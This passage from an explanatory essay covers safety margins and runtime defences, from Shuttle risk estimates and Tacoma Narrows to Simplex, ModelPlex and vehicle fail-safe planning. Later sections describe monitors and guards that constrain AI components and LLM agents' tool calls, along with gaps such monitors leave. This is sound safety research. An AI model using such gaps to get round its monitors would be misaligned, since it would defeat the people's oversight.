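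Each result uses a number instead of a list of the kinds of trouble: 0.25 for the gain, U for the push, and f for the faulty computers. The mathematics does not help estimate that number. Each result also assumes that the trouble enters in a particular way, whether through the feedback connection, as a push added to the motion, or in at most f separate machines. If the machines run identical software, one shared bug can make them all faulty at once, and then the theorem no longer applies.

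### How much past analyses left out

Some evidence on how large a margin should be comes from spaceflight, where engineers estimate the chance of an accident by probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They construct accident scenarios and add up their probabilities. In the NASA-funded paper *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett tried to measure the risk that these sums omit.

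For the Space Shuttle, Benjamin and colleagues used the detailed risk model that NASA built after the loss of Columbia in 2003. Other analysts had already applied the model to earlier flights and estimated a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew on the first one. A 1982 study had put the risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. To estimate what a detailed assessment would have predicted at the time, Benjamin and colleagues reset the probabilities of booster failure and debris strikes as if the two fatal accidents had not revealed those dangers. The actual risk was about five times the predicted risk just before Challenger's last launch in 1986, the programme's twenty-fifth flight, and about three times by the eighty-seventh.

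Changes to the vehicle could also raise the risk. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank, more debris struck the orbiter, and the estimated probability of losing the crew rose by about 80 per cent.

For other launchers, the team compared early failures with later ones. Among nineteen launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998, 28 per cent of the early launches failed, against a long-run average of 7 per cent. This fourfold difference does not measure forecast error, because most of these programmes never carried out a PRA. Part of the improvement may reflect better technology. The nuclear comparison does involve a forecast: the Reactor Safety Study, a US assessment from 1975, predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012 there had been three accidents in 15,080 reactor-years, counting Fukushima as one. That is about four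 times the predicted rate, though three accidents are a small sample.

The team used this record to derive a margin ratio, which is the probability of loss to allow for unknown and underappreciated risks divided by the probability of loss from known risks. If NASA accepts a total risk of 1 in 100 and the ratio is 4, the calculated risk must be no more than 1 in 500. The last column below shows the result of the same arithmetic for each suggested ratio.

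| Margin ratio | Conditions | Main basis | Highest calculated risk if the limit is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 125 flights or equivalent, and the risk has levelled off | mature launchers | 1 in 100 |
| about 1 | new system, familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost | Delta | 1 in 200 |
| about 2 | new technology, moderate time pressure, cost and schedule at least equal to safety | Atlas | 1 in 300 |
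| about 4 | new technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety | Space Shuttle | 1 in 500 |
| up to 9 | technology well beyond experience, extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule | Molniya and Soyuz | 1 in 1,000 |

These figures are rough. The team bases a ratio of 1 on the Delta rocket, even though it estimated that early Deltas had almost no unknown risk because engineers had already corrected the faults of a predecessor. Choosing a row also requires managers to judge how hierarchical their organisation's management is and how much its leaders care about safety, and few will judge themselves impartially.

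A more basic limit is that the ratios measure neglect of known dangers as much as ignorance of new ones. Benjamin and colleagues class both Shuttle accidents as underappreciated rather than unknown, since engineers already knew that cold could disable the booster seals and that foam could damage the orbiter. The ratios also leave out any danger that has not yet become apparent. Even so, using a historical multiplier is better than assuming that the omitted risk is zero, and engineers could apply one to the error rate ε in a proof about an automated vehicle.

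### Tacoma Narrows: strength in the wrong direction

A safety margin can be large enough and still protect against the wrong thing. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened on 1 July 1940 with a main span of 853 metres. On 7 November it twisted apart in a wind of about 64 kilometres per hour, which the state transport department's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* describes as relatively light.

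The federal government appointed three engineers, Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, to investigate. In *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (1941), they attributed the failure to excessive oscillation rather than a lack of strength. They found the bridge well designed to resist all the static forces, including wind, that designers of similar bridges usually considered (quoted in STRUCTURE magazine, 2022).

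Textbooks often explain the collapse as resonance, in which regular gusts match a structure's natural rhythm. STRUCTURE magazine rejects this because the wind at the site varied too much to supply the regular push. The deck's own motion altered the flow of air around it, and the altered flow drove the motion further. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reduce this to an equation for the oscillation θ:

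θ″ + (b − a)θ′ + ω²θ = 0

Here b is the natural damping of the bridge, ω is the frequency at which it would oscillate without damping, and a is the effect of the wind, which depends on the wind speed. While a is smaller than b, any oscillation dies away. Once a exceeds b, the peaks grow in proportion to e^((a − b)t/2).

Extra strength helps little when the twisting grows exponentially. If the peaks double every minute, a bridge that can survive twice as much twisting lasts one minute longer. According to the notes, the real growth was slower than the equation implies, but the bridge still broke. The designers had allowed for the wind as a load, but it changed the damping term instead, just as the spilled cargo changes the steering coefficient rather than the sideways push.

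This was the fourth item on Hansson's list, a failure mechanism missing from the designers' analysis. Their strength margin did not cover it. A safety factor protects against an unknown mechanism only if that mechanism uses up the same reserve as the known ones.

### The O-ring "safety factor of three"

The Challenger accident shows how people can claim a margin that does not exist. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the Shuttle's solid-fuel boosters. On some flights before the accident, hot gas had eroded the rings, in one case to a depth of a third of the radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one radius. NASA officials concluded that they had a safety factor of three.

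The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* compares the officials' reasoning to claiming a safety factor of three for a bridge after a beam has cracked a third of the way through under its normal load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, even if it is still standing, because the designers did not intend the beam to crack. NASA had not designed the rings to erode either. The erosion meant that something was happening that the engineers did not understand, so they had no grounds for expecting the next flight to cause less than three times the damage.

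Officials also had a formula for the erosion, but it was a curve fitted to data rather than derived from an understanding of the process. Feynman pointed out that some measurements were twice the value on the curve, which alone accounted for much of the supposed safety factor. Gas had also leaked past rings with little or no erosion, so erosion depth did not reliably measure how close a joint was to failing.

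He found a similar loss of margin in the Shuttle's main engines. The original rule, which followed aviation practice, required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to certify. For certain turbine blades, NASA dropped the factor of two and set the limit at 1,375 seconds of equivalent full-power running, the point at which inspectors had first found cracks. In later tests, cracks appeared at 1,150 seconds. Officials then argued that only a broken blade, not a cracked one, counted as a failure.

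### What the defenders of margins can reply

Feynman's criticism is compatible with using safety factors. It implies that engineers should measure a margin from the point where a part stops working as designed and treat any use of that margin as a warning. Officials following this rule would have investigated the first eroded O-ring before flying again.

Tacoma Narrows is harder for defenders to explain, but they can find an answer in the history of its design. The state's engineer, Clark Eldridge, had planned to stiffen the deck with open trusses 7.6 metres deep. The consulting engineer Leon Moisseiff replaced them with solid girders only 2.4 metres deep, which made the bridge cheaper and slimmer. He justified the change with a refined theory of how suspension bridges carry a static wind load. The deep trusses would have been much stiffer and would have let the wind through. They might have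 saved the bridge from a mechanism that neither man's calculations included, although nobody could have justified them by calculation at the time. Defenders can therefore argue for keeping some of the old reserve when a better analysis seems to make it unnecessary, and for reserves of stiffness and damping as well as strength. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) places safety reserves alongside three other groups of measures: inherently safe design, systems that fail safely, and procedural safeguards.

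For the delivery vehicle, the natural margin is extra distance. Clausen and Cantwell use the three-second rule for drivers as an everyday example of a safety factor. At 25 metres per second, three seconds amount to 75 metres, while the proof for a dry road requires 41. By the gap formula, 75 metres is enough if the vehicle can brake with at least 0.38 g, well below the 0.6 g that the engineers assumed. Worn pads, wet leaves or a thin smear of oil might all reduce braking by that much, and the vehicle would stop in time even if no sensor detected a problem. On the film of spilled cargo, 75 metres is far too short, so the vehicle would have to detect the loss of grip.

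## Checking assumptions at run time and falling back

A vehicle that detects a loss of grip also needs a safe response. Engineers can design that response in advance, and some researchers also want to prove it safe. A formally guaranteed system would then include a general defence, and part of its guarantee would still hold when its main assumptions failed.

### A smaller promise outside the listed scenarios

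Dalrymple and colleagues outline this design in an example about automated driving. The vehicle satisfies a full specification in a set of specified scenarios and a smaller core specification outside them. The full specification could be a "rulebook" of prioritised driving rules. Runtime monitors check whether the assumptions about the operational design domain (ODD) still hold. If an assumption fails, a backup system takes over with a fallback, a simpler behaviour for when the vehicle cannot or should not continue normally. The backup has its own world model, which assumes less about the surroundings. There can be several levels of backup.

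The full specification for the delivery vehicle might require it to follow its route, stay in its lane, obey traffic law and avoid collisions. The proof that it meets this specification might assume a correct map, readable lane markings and braking of at least 0.6 g. The core specification might only require the vehicle to stop without hitting anything, and its proof might assume only working distance sensors, some limits on how other vehicles move, and braking of at least 0.3 g.

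Road workers may then paint new lane markings over the old ones, or a town may close a street for a festival that is not on the map. Either event breaks the full proof but not the core proof. The best argument for the design is that whenever engineers remove an assumption from the backup's proof, the proof also covers every condition that would have broken that assumption, including conditions nobody has named.

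The backup must also take over while it can still succeed. Suppose the delivery vehicle is following at 41 metres, the RSS gap for a dry road, when its grip drops to 0.3 g and the required gap rises to 100 metres. The backup then starts from a position that its proof does not cover. To avoid this, the vehicle must either always keep a 100-metre gap or get enough warning to drop back. Dalrymple and colleagues want the monitors to trigger the backup "predictively", which requires warning. Both options restrict normal driving before anything has gone wrong.

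### Simplex: a complex controller with a simple one behind it

The computer scientist Lui Sha developed the Simplex architecture, a general method for setting such restrictions. Crenshaw (2008), in a thesis that Sha supervised, summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting example. A programmer has a fast program that is too complex to verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that she has verified. She lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list, while a small verified component prevents it from adding, deleting or changing any. When the fast program finishes, the same component checks the order in one pass. If the order is wrong, or the fast program takes too long, bubble sort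 sorts the list instead. The final list is correct whatever bugs the fast program contains. Sha points out that this would still be true if a person did the sorting in place of the fast program.

A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether the command is right. Simplex therefore checks where the command would lead. Engineers first work out the states from which the simple controller can return the system to stability. Before the complex controller's command takes effect, the switching logic predicts the resulting state. If the simple controller could recover from that state, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one. Otherwise, the switching logic rejects it and the simple controller takes over.

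Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller uses sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of flight that the secondary controller can stabilise.

If the engineers have done their work correctly, they can prove that the system stays recoverable whatever the complex controller does. Sha adds three requirements: faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller, the simple controller must run on time, and it must work despite every fault in a stated fault model. The proof also relies on a model of the physical system, which the switch uses to predict the next state and the engineers use to calculate which states are recoverable. The sorting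 program doesn't need such a model, because the whole list is in the computer's memory. Simplex is therefore a general defence against errors in the complex software, but ice on a wing can make both the prediction and the set of recoverable states wrong.

### ModelPlex: a check derived from the proof

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) deals with errors in the physical model. It takes a verified model and derives the exact conditions that measurements must meet for the safety proof to apply to the real system.

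Their running example is a water tank with level x and maximum level m. A controller measures the level, chooses a net inflow f, and measures again within ε seconds. In the model, the level changes at exactly the rate f, and the controller must choose

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x) / ε

Even if the flow continues for the full ε seconds, the level rises by at most m − x. Mitsch and Platzer can therefore prove that a tank that starts between empty and full never overflows.

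A real tank may behave differently from the model. If the next measurement, x⁺, comes after t seconds, the two measurements fit the model only if f obeyed the limit above and

x⁺ = x + f·t, with 0 ≤ t ≤ ε and x⁺ ≥ 0

The monitor can check the controller's choice of f before the valves move, but it can check x⁺ only afterwards.

Suppose the 100-litre tank contains 95 litres and its controller measures the level every 10 seconds. The controller may add up to 0.5 litres per second. It chooses 0.4, so the next reading should be 99 litres. If the reading is 99.5, the monitor reports a violation although the tank has not overflowed. Rain might have come in through an open hatch, or a valve might be leaking. The engineers did not need to list either cause, because the monitor compares the measured level with the level the equation predicts.

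According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), engineers use ModelPlex monitors much as they use those in Simplex, but ModelPlex monitors come with a proof of correctness and check the whole model as well as the control decisions. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to imperfect sensors. Real systems need this extension because a noisy reading will almost never match the model's equations exactly.

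After a violation, the system switches to a fail-safe action. Mitsch and Platzer can prove this action safe only if there is a limit to how far reality departs from the model. In the tank, suppose at most d litres per second of stray water can enter. Up to d × ε litres may arrive before the next measurement, so the controller must leave room for them:

f ≤ (m − x) / ε − d

With d at 0.05, the highest permitted inflow falls from 0.5 to 0.45 litres per second, and the tank contains at most 100 litres at the next measurement. The controller can then drain it at 1 litre per second, much faster than the stray water enters. If 2 litres per second were entering, the tank would overflow before the next measurement, and draining at the full rate would not keep up. Mitsch and Platzer describe the fail-safe action as "best-effort mitigation" rather than guaranteed safety when the deviation has no limit.

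As with the theorems about safety margins, engineers have to justify this limit from outside the proof. A passed check also shows only that the state already reached is safe, not that the model will fit during the next ten seconds.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies this approach to RSS. It refines a formal version of the rules into controllers that inherit the safety proof. The offline proof shows that every state the model can reach is safe, and the monitor checks that the model could have produced the step between two measured states. A vehicle cruising over the spilled cargo might pass this check until it brakes, since the loss of grip may not affect its motion before then.

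### Proceeding only while a safe stop is available

Verifying every traffic situation in advance is impossible. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, estimate that there are at least 10⁸² of them, even with only ten other road users, five lanes and twenty possible values for each variable. They verify only the situation that the vehicle is in, and repeat the process in every planning cycle:

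1. The safety software predicts every position that other road users could reach within a short time, given physical limits and traffic rules.
2. It takes the first part of the path that the vehicle's planner wants to follow and adds a fail-safe trajectory, a path that branches off and leads to a safe state.
3. It calculates all the space that the vehicle might occupy along the combined path, allowing for sensor noise and disturbances.
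4. If this space never overlaps with the predicted positions of others, the vehicle drives the first part and stores the fail-safe trajectory. If no new combination passes, it follows the trajectory stored in the previous cycle.

The condition for a collision-free path is

O_vehicle(t) ∩ O_others(t) = ∅ for every t from 0 to h

where O stands for the space that the vehicle or the others might occupy at time t, and h is the length of the path in seconds. A vehicle that starts with a verified fail-safe trajectory will therefore always have one. The planner can be a neural network that nobody has verified, because the vehicle never follows a plan that has not passed the check. A redundant memory holds the stored trajectory, so the vehicle can follow it even if the computer that plans new ones fails.

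Suppose the delivery vehicle is driving at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) towards the crest of a hill on a one-way road. It plans every 0.2 seconds and sees 84 metres of clear road. Its fail-safe trajectory brakes at 4 m/s². *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses this value as a compromise, since gentler braking would be more comfortable but would need more clear road and make the vehicle drive more cautiously.

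The vehicle checks whether it can drive for one more cycle and then stop. It would cover 25 × 0.2 = 5 metres in the cycle and 25² / (2 × 4) = 78.1 metres while braking, or 83.1 metres in total. This fits within 84 metres, so it continues. After 5 metres it detects a fallen tree 80 metres ahead. Another cycle would again require 83.1 metres, so the new plan fails the check. The vehicle brakes at once, as the stored plan requires, and stops 1.9 metres before the tree. It would have done the same for a boulder, because it needs to know only that something is blocking the road.

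The same stored plan fails on the film of spilled cargo, where the vehicle can brake at only 0.1 g. It would need about 319 metres to stop and would hit the tree at about 78 km/h. The calculation of the space the vehicle might occupy was based on smaller disturbances. Engineers could have assumed braking of 0.1 g from the start, but this would limit the vehicle to about 45 km/h wherever it can see only 84 metres ahead. If they assumed 2 m/s², the limit would be about 65 km/h.

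Pek and colleagues also assume at first that other vehicles do not reverse in their lanes or move into a lane for oncoming traffic. In their tests, they assume that vehicles accelerate at no more than 8 m/s² and pedestrians at no more than 0.6 m/s², although a child who starts to run can easily exceed the pedestrian limit. If a road user breaks an assumption, the software drops it for that road user and predicts a wider range of movement. This fallback is useful, but it starts only after someone has broken an assumption, and by then a safe path may no longer exist.

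*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls the resulting property "legal safety", meaning that the vehicle causes no accident as long as others obey traffic rules. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, also limit their guarantee to the uncertainties and behaviours in their model. They demonstrated the method in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

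A trajectory guaranteed to be safe for the next few seconds also has to end in a state where the vehicle can safely remain. According to Pek, earlier methods gave no guarantees over an unlimited time and could not keep up with planners that update 20 or more times per second. A fail-safe trajectory can end outside the vehicle's own lane, as in one highway test by Pek and colleagues where the planned trajectory swerved onto the shoulder. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) builds the idea into the planner itself by requiring each behaviour, such as following a lane, to supply a fail-safe trajectory alongside its preferred path.

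### Simpler guards for AI components

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) also want to protect complex systems with simpler ones, but they call guaranteed safe AI speculative. They think nobody understands the inner workings of machine-learned components well enough to show that these components almost never fail. They would trust them as little as possible and surround them with guards, ideally conventional software that engineers can verify thoroughly.

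A run-time guard works well when it can measure what it needs without AI. For example, an AI system might fly an unmanned aircraft inside a permitted block of airspace while a conventional navigation system checks its position and a conventional guidance system takes over if it strays. This check works without a list of reasons the aircraft might stray. A guard for a self-driving car, however, has to locate other road users, which usually takes machine learning.

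Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between a system's local model, which represents the objects around it, and its domain model, which describes how they move. Engineers can write and verify the domain model, but the local model depends on perception software. If that software misses a pedestrian, the local model will not include her, and a guard that uses the same model will approve a path straight through her.

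Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, as she walked a bicycle across the road. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", then alternated between the two before briefly settling on a bicycle. Because the classification kept changing, the software never correctly predicted her path. A simpler guard could treat everything as an unclassified object and leave a generous space around it. Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible, but hard to prove, that such a guard would be more trustworthy.

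One layered design follows the example of nuclear power plants. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within safe limits, and a shutdown system stops it if that fails. Only the shutdown system has to meet the strictest safety requirements. The limitation system is meant to make shutdowns rare, because they are disruptive and expensive.

In a self-driving car, the upper layers could be two different AI systems, one for driving and one for safety, with conventional emergency braking as the last layer. If the driving system misclassifies an obstacle as a cardboard box and is about to run over it, the safety system might change lanes early as a precaution. If it doesn't, the emergency system would brake hard at the last moment.

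The argument for relying on the last layer resembles the one for FLEX. Accidents have many causes, but by the last second only a few responses are possible, mainly braking and swerving, so the exact cause no longer matters. Bloomfield and Rushby present this argument but also give evidence against it. One study sorted 5.9 million accidents with human drivers into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. In tests by the American Automobile Association, automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and did nothing against sideways collisions at intersections. San Francisco also reported dozens of cases in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services, which a collision guard is not designed to prevent.

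Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight architectures, from an unguarded AI system to one with a set of backup guards. Each guard covers a "micro-ODD", a small operating domain such as dense traffic or highway driving, and a detector chooses between them. Radar and emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while a highway guard might use cameras to look further ahead and reduce speed. Specialised guards should cause fewer false alarms and less abrupt braking. But this design is somewhat less general, because the detector must identify which of the listed domains the car is in.

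### Learned world models and software agents

Runtime checks become more important as researchers increasingly train world models on data instead of writing them by hand, because engineers may not know what a learned model leaves out. A model can give well-calibrated probabilities for the futures it represents and still omit a danger entirely. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that better calibration cannot recover such a danger.

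Ma and colleagues propose that the system check, before it acts, whether its observations are recent, whether its learned model applies to the situation, and whether a backup is feasible. It could then act, change its plan, gather more information, wait or abandon the action. For example, a humanoid robot carrying a load on a floor that may be slippery might test its footing before taking a step. If the test fails, the robot cannot just freeze, because it has to keep its balance. The proposal is a research direction, and its value depends on whether engineers can build checks that detect when a learned model no longer applies.

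Experimental results already exist for software agents that use large language models to carry out tasks by calling tools, such as an airline's booking system. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a structured plan, which an automated verifier checks before the agent calls any tool. Suppose an airline allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking and requires the agent to confirm first that the passenger has not taken any of the flights. A plan that checks the time but not the flight status fails verification, and the agent has to repair it.

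The agent may still depart from a verified plan, so a monitor checks each tool call against the rules and blocks any violation. The agent can then recover by using the plan to see which permitted steps remain. In 207 tasks with four language models, the system never violated its specifications, while the best alternative complied in at most 93 per cent of cases. The system's task completion rate was also 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative, depending on the model and benchmark.

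The monitor blocks every call that would break a specification, so the perfect compliance record is less surprising than the gain in completed tasks. He and colleagues wrote the specifications with help from a language model, then checked them against the policies clause by clause. This review will not catch a danger that the policies omit, and the monitor will approve a harmful call that no rule forbids. In the terms used for vehicles, this is a permissive definition. He and colleagues also offer a stricter mode, closer to a restrictive definition, in which the agent may take only steps that the verified plan allows.

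One of their checks does protect against unforeseen changes outside the agent. Each tool has a contract specifying what its result should look like, and the plan's proof relies on these contracts. If a result violates its contract, the proof no longer applies, so the system stops regardless of the cause, which could be a software update or a corrupted database, for example. As with the water tank, though, the system can detect only problems that show up in something it checks.

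### What has changed in ARIA's programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, supports work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's original thesis, published in early 2024, aimed to show that advanced AI could operate under mathematical guarantees in business and in safety-critical work. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers".

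In May 2026 the programme's director, Nora Ammann, set out a revised thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, so ARIA cancelled the programme's machine learning strand and moved the £18 million reserved for it into tools for formal modelling and verification. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, and the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. It will fund software-only applications, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

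Ammann's plan still includes runtime checks and backups. She wants tools that compare incoming observations with the mathematical model of the environment and alert people to anomalies that may affect safety. For systems that control physical processes, she describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate covering the behaviour of all three together.

Cybersecurity is a reasonable place to start, because engineers can model a program's code much more completely than a motorway. But Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs left out.

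ARIA's new tools are meant to let many AI agents produce models and proofs at a scale human teams cannot match. As they do, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. If proofs become easier to produce, it could also become practical to prove several backups for the same system, each with fewer assumptions than the last.

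## The objection that every such defence contains a list of its own

Even the last in a series of proven backups depends on some assumptions. Sceptics of general defences therefore argue that designers who stop listing dangers come to rely on a different list, the conditions in which the defence itself works, and may never write it down.

A fire engine can in principle replace a failed pump whatever caused the failure, but workers at Fukushima Daiichi discovered some of the conditions this defence depends on when they tried to cool the reactors with fire engines. According to *Lessons Learned from the Nuclear Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi* (2012), by the US industry body the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, staff in the emergency centre wrongly assumed that a condenser was still cooling the first reactor, so they worried more about the second. High pressure in the containment made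 it harder for low-pressure pumps to get water into the reactors. Staff also had trouble finding the plant's connection points for the fire engines, because debris was in the way and nobody had added them to the drawings.

Sceptics raise the same objection to other safety measures. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, has criticised the assumptions behind FLEX, and Bryant Walker Smith and Philip Koopman question whether a stopped vehicle is safe.

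A trigger also needs a definition of trouble. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a system can detect and correct its errors only if engineers have defined its requirements well enough for it to recognise an error. They add that complex systems often fail through unforeseen interactions among components that are all working as specified. A monitor that checks each component against its specification would not detect such a failure.

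### Two worlds that look the same

Sceptics can turn this objection into a general argument against guarantees:

1. A policy is a rule that determines a system's next action from everything it has observed and done so far. It can include monitors and backups.
2. At some moment the system has a history h, and its policy π selects the action π(h).
3. One can describe an environment E that would have produced exactly the same history, but in which π(h) causes harm.
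4. The system cannot tell E from the environment it is actually in, because the history is all it has to go on.
5. No policy can therefore guarantee that it will avoid harm in every environment that fits its observations.

In symbols, for every π and every h there is an E that fits h where π(h) is harmful. Suppose the delivery vehicle is driving on a dry, empty stretch of motorway. If its policy is to continue, E can be a world where water has hollowed out the ground under the road ahead but left the surface intact. If its policy is to stop, E can be a world where the brakes have failed on a lorry coming up behind. Choosing at random does not help, because any action the vehicle might take is harmful in some such world.

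The argument is related to David Hume's problem of induction, which is that past experience cannot logically guarantee what will happen next. The argument is sound as long as people judge the policy by its outcomes and require it to be safe in every describable world. Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world models from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Level 5 has no world model, because the safety specification holds in all possible worlds. The argument shows that no system can reach this level for a specification such as "nobody gets hurt".

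A system can meet some specifications about its own outputs without assumptions about the outside world. Sha's sorting program returns a correctly ordered list whatever happens outside the computer, as long as the computer works. Engineers could likewise prove that a controller never requests braking harder than 4 m/s². But to show that this limit prevents a collision, they need a world model, which brings in assumptions about the environment. Those assumptions remain even without an explicit model, which Dalrymple and colleagues call Level 0. According to them, the assumptions are then implicit in the training data and in how engineers built the system.

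### Why a shorter list can still help

The argument shows that each policy is harmful in some world, but not that every policy is harmful in the same world. Stopping would be safe in the world with the hollow road, and continuing would be safe in the one with the runaway lorry. Designers still have to judge which world is more likely, and the argument does not help them because it applies equally to every policy.

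The impossibility argument implies only that some possible worlds will always remain uncovered, so a defence that relies on fewer assumptions can still be an improvement. Suppose the proof for a vehicle's normal driving relies on five assumptions, and the proof for its backup relies on only two of them. If each assumption holds on 99 per cent of trips, independently of the others, all five hold on about 95.1 per cent of trips and the two on about 98.0 per cent. The backup could then protect the vehicle on an extra 2.9 per cent of trips.

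Sceptics can fairly object that this calculation leaves out the monitor that triggers the backup. If the monitor detects only half the cases in which the backup is needed, the gain falls to about 1.5 per cent. A false alarm can also do harm by making the vehicle brake sharply when it was driving safely. A general defence is therefore an improvement only if the protection it adds outweighs the failures and false alarms it introduces.

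The kind of assumption matters as well as the number. A technician can test a pump every month, check that a drawing is up to date and walk the route to a connection point, but nobody can check in advance how large next year's flood will be.

### Dickson's critique and the reply

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson raises a similar objection to guaranteed safe AI. He argues that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that engineers can at best prove things about rough approximations of the physical world over short periods.

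One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to look for design errors in its landing system. The verification could not guarantee a safe landing, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. Missions to Mars have failed about half the time, and according to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50 per cent to about 40 per cent.

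The gap is wider for some of the proposed uses in AI safety. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying that the risk from a DNA sequence is below a set limit before a machine synthesises it. Dickson replies that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, chosen for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the demand to a thousand years of progress in microbiology, though he supports using AI to write verified software.

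Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that her machine is the one the proof describes. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, so the guarantee would depend on repeated physical inspections. The assumption that a machine matches its description is easy to overlook, as the outdated drawings at Fukushima Daiichi show.

Some of his criticism targets a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. He thinks supporters of guaranteed safe AI are mostly seeking a failure rate of zero, whereas their definition also accepts an upper limit on the probability of harm. But calculating a trustworthy limit still requires a model of how the harm could occur, so his main objection stands.

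Dalrymple and colleagues had published replies to the complexity objection a few months earlier. One is that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. This reply is weak because an attacker needs to understand only one route to harm, while a safety proof has to cover all of them. Accidents also require no understanding, since the delivery vehicle can crash on the spilled cargo without any model of it.

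Their better reply is that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They conclude that if nobody can build a model good enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably no method can ensure it. That is plausible if the goal is to ensure it, but a portable pump can lower a risk even if nobody can prove by how much.

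Writing down an assumption also protects people only if someone acts when there is reason to doubt it. The owner of Fukushima Daiichi had an explicit figure for the largest tsunami, which it raised to 5.7 metres above sea level in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. In 2008 its engineers also calculated a possible height of 15.7 metres, based on an earthquake elsewhere on the coast. Managers doubted the calculation and asked outside experts to review the method. INPO reports that the review was still under way when the tsunami struck.

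### The cables at Fukushima Daini

David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, two founders of resilience engineering, share the sceptics' premise that plans and equipment are made for the situations their designers imagined. They conclude that an organisation relies on adaptable people to handle surprises, so safety work should give those people the skills, spare capacity and authority to improvise.

Fukushima Daini, a plant with four reactors 12 kilometres south of Fukushima Daiichi, is a good case for them. All four reactors were running when the earthquake struck, and they shut down automatically. The tsunami then flooded seven of the eight buildings that housed the equipment for transferring the reactors' heat to the sea. Only the third reactor still had a working system for doing this.

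*The Heroic Mission to Save Fukushima Daini*, an article based on interviews with the staff, describes the response. Workers who had inspected the damage suggested running cables from the third reactor's power supply to the other three. The plant's superintendent, Naohiro Masuda, refused because he did not want to overload the one cooling system that had survived. He told them to bring power from a waste-processing building about 800 metres away.

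About 200 people laid 9 kilometres of cable in 30 hours, winding it around buildings and other obstacles. The job would normally take 20 people with construction machinery a month. The cable was 5 centimetres thick and weighed about 5 kilograms per metre, or 45 tonnes in all. Catholic University (2023) instead says the team had about 24 hours to lay the cable by hand, while INPO gives 36 hours for the cable and the new pump motors together.

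The motors arrived by helicopter and lorry, but the plant's staff could not unload them, because contractors normally did such work. A few contractors were still on site and unloaded them. Cooling returned to the first reactor just after 1 a.m. on 14 March, about 58 hours after the earthquake. If it had taken two hours longer, operators would have had to release steam from the containment into the air. By that afternoon all four reactors had cooling again.

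Masuda has since argued for training people to shut down, cool and contain a reactor, rather than trying to build plants that withstand every unforeseen event. In *The Crisis Response at the Other FUKUSHIMA*, Nakanishi (2022) credits the plant's survival to how its staff made sense of events together, felt able to speak up, and communicated across organisational boundaries.

The crew also had advantages that the crew at Fukushima Daiichi lacked. One power line from the grid still worked, as did the batteries and the control-room instruments. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) concludes that the outcome could have been far worse without that line. People improvised at Fukushima Daiichi too. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2012), teams carrying radiation alarms went into the plant to open two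 vent valves by hand. One team succeeded, but the other had to turn back when the radiation became too high. Comparing the two plants cannot separate the effect of the crews' skill from the effect of the tsunami's damage to their equipment.

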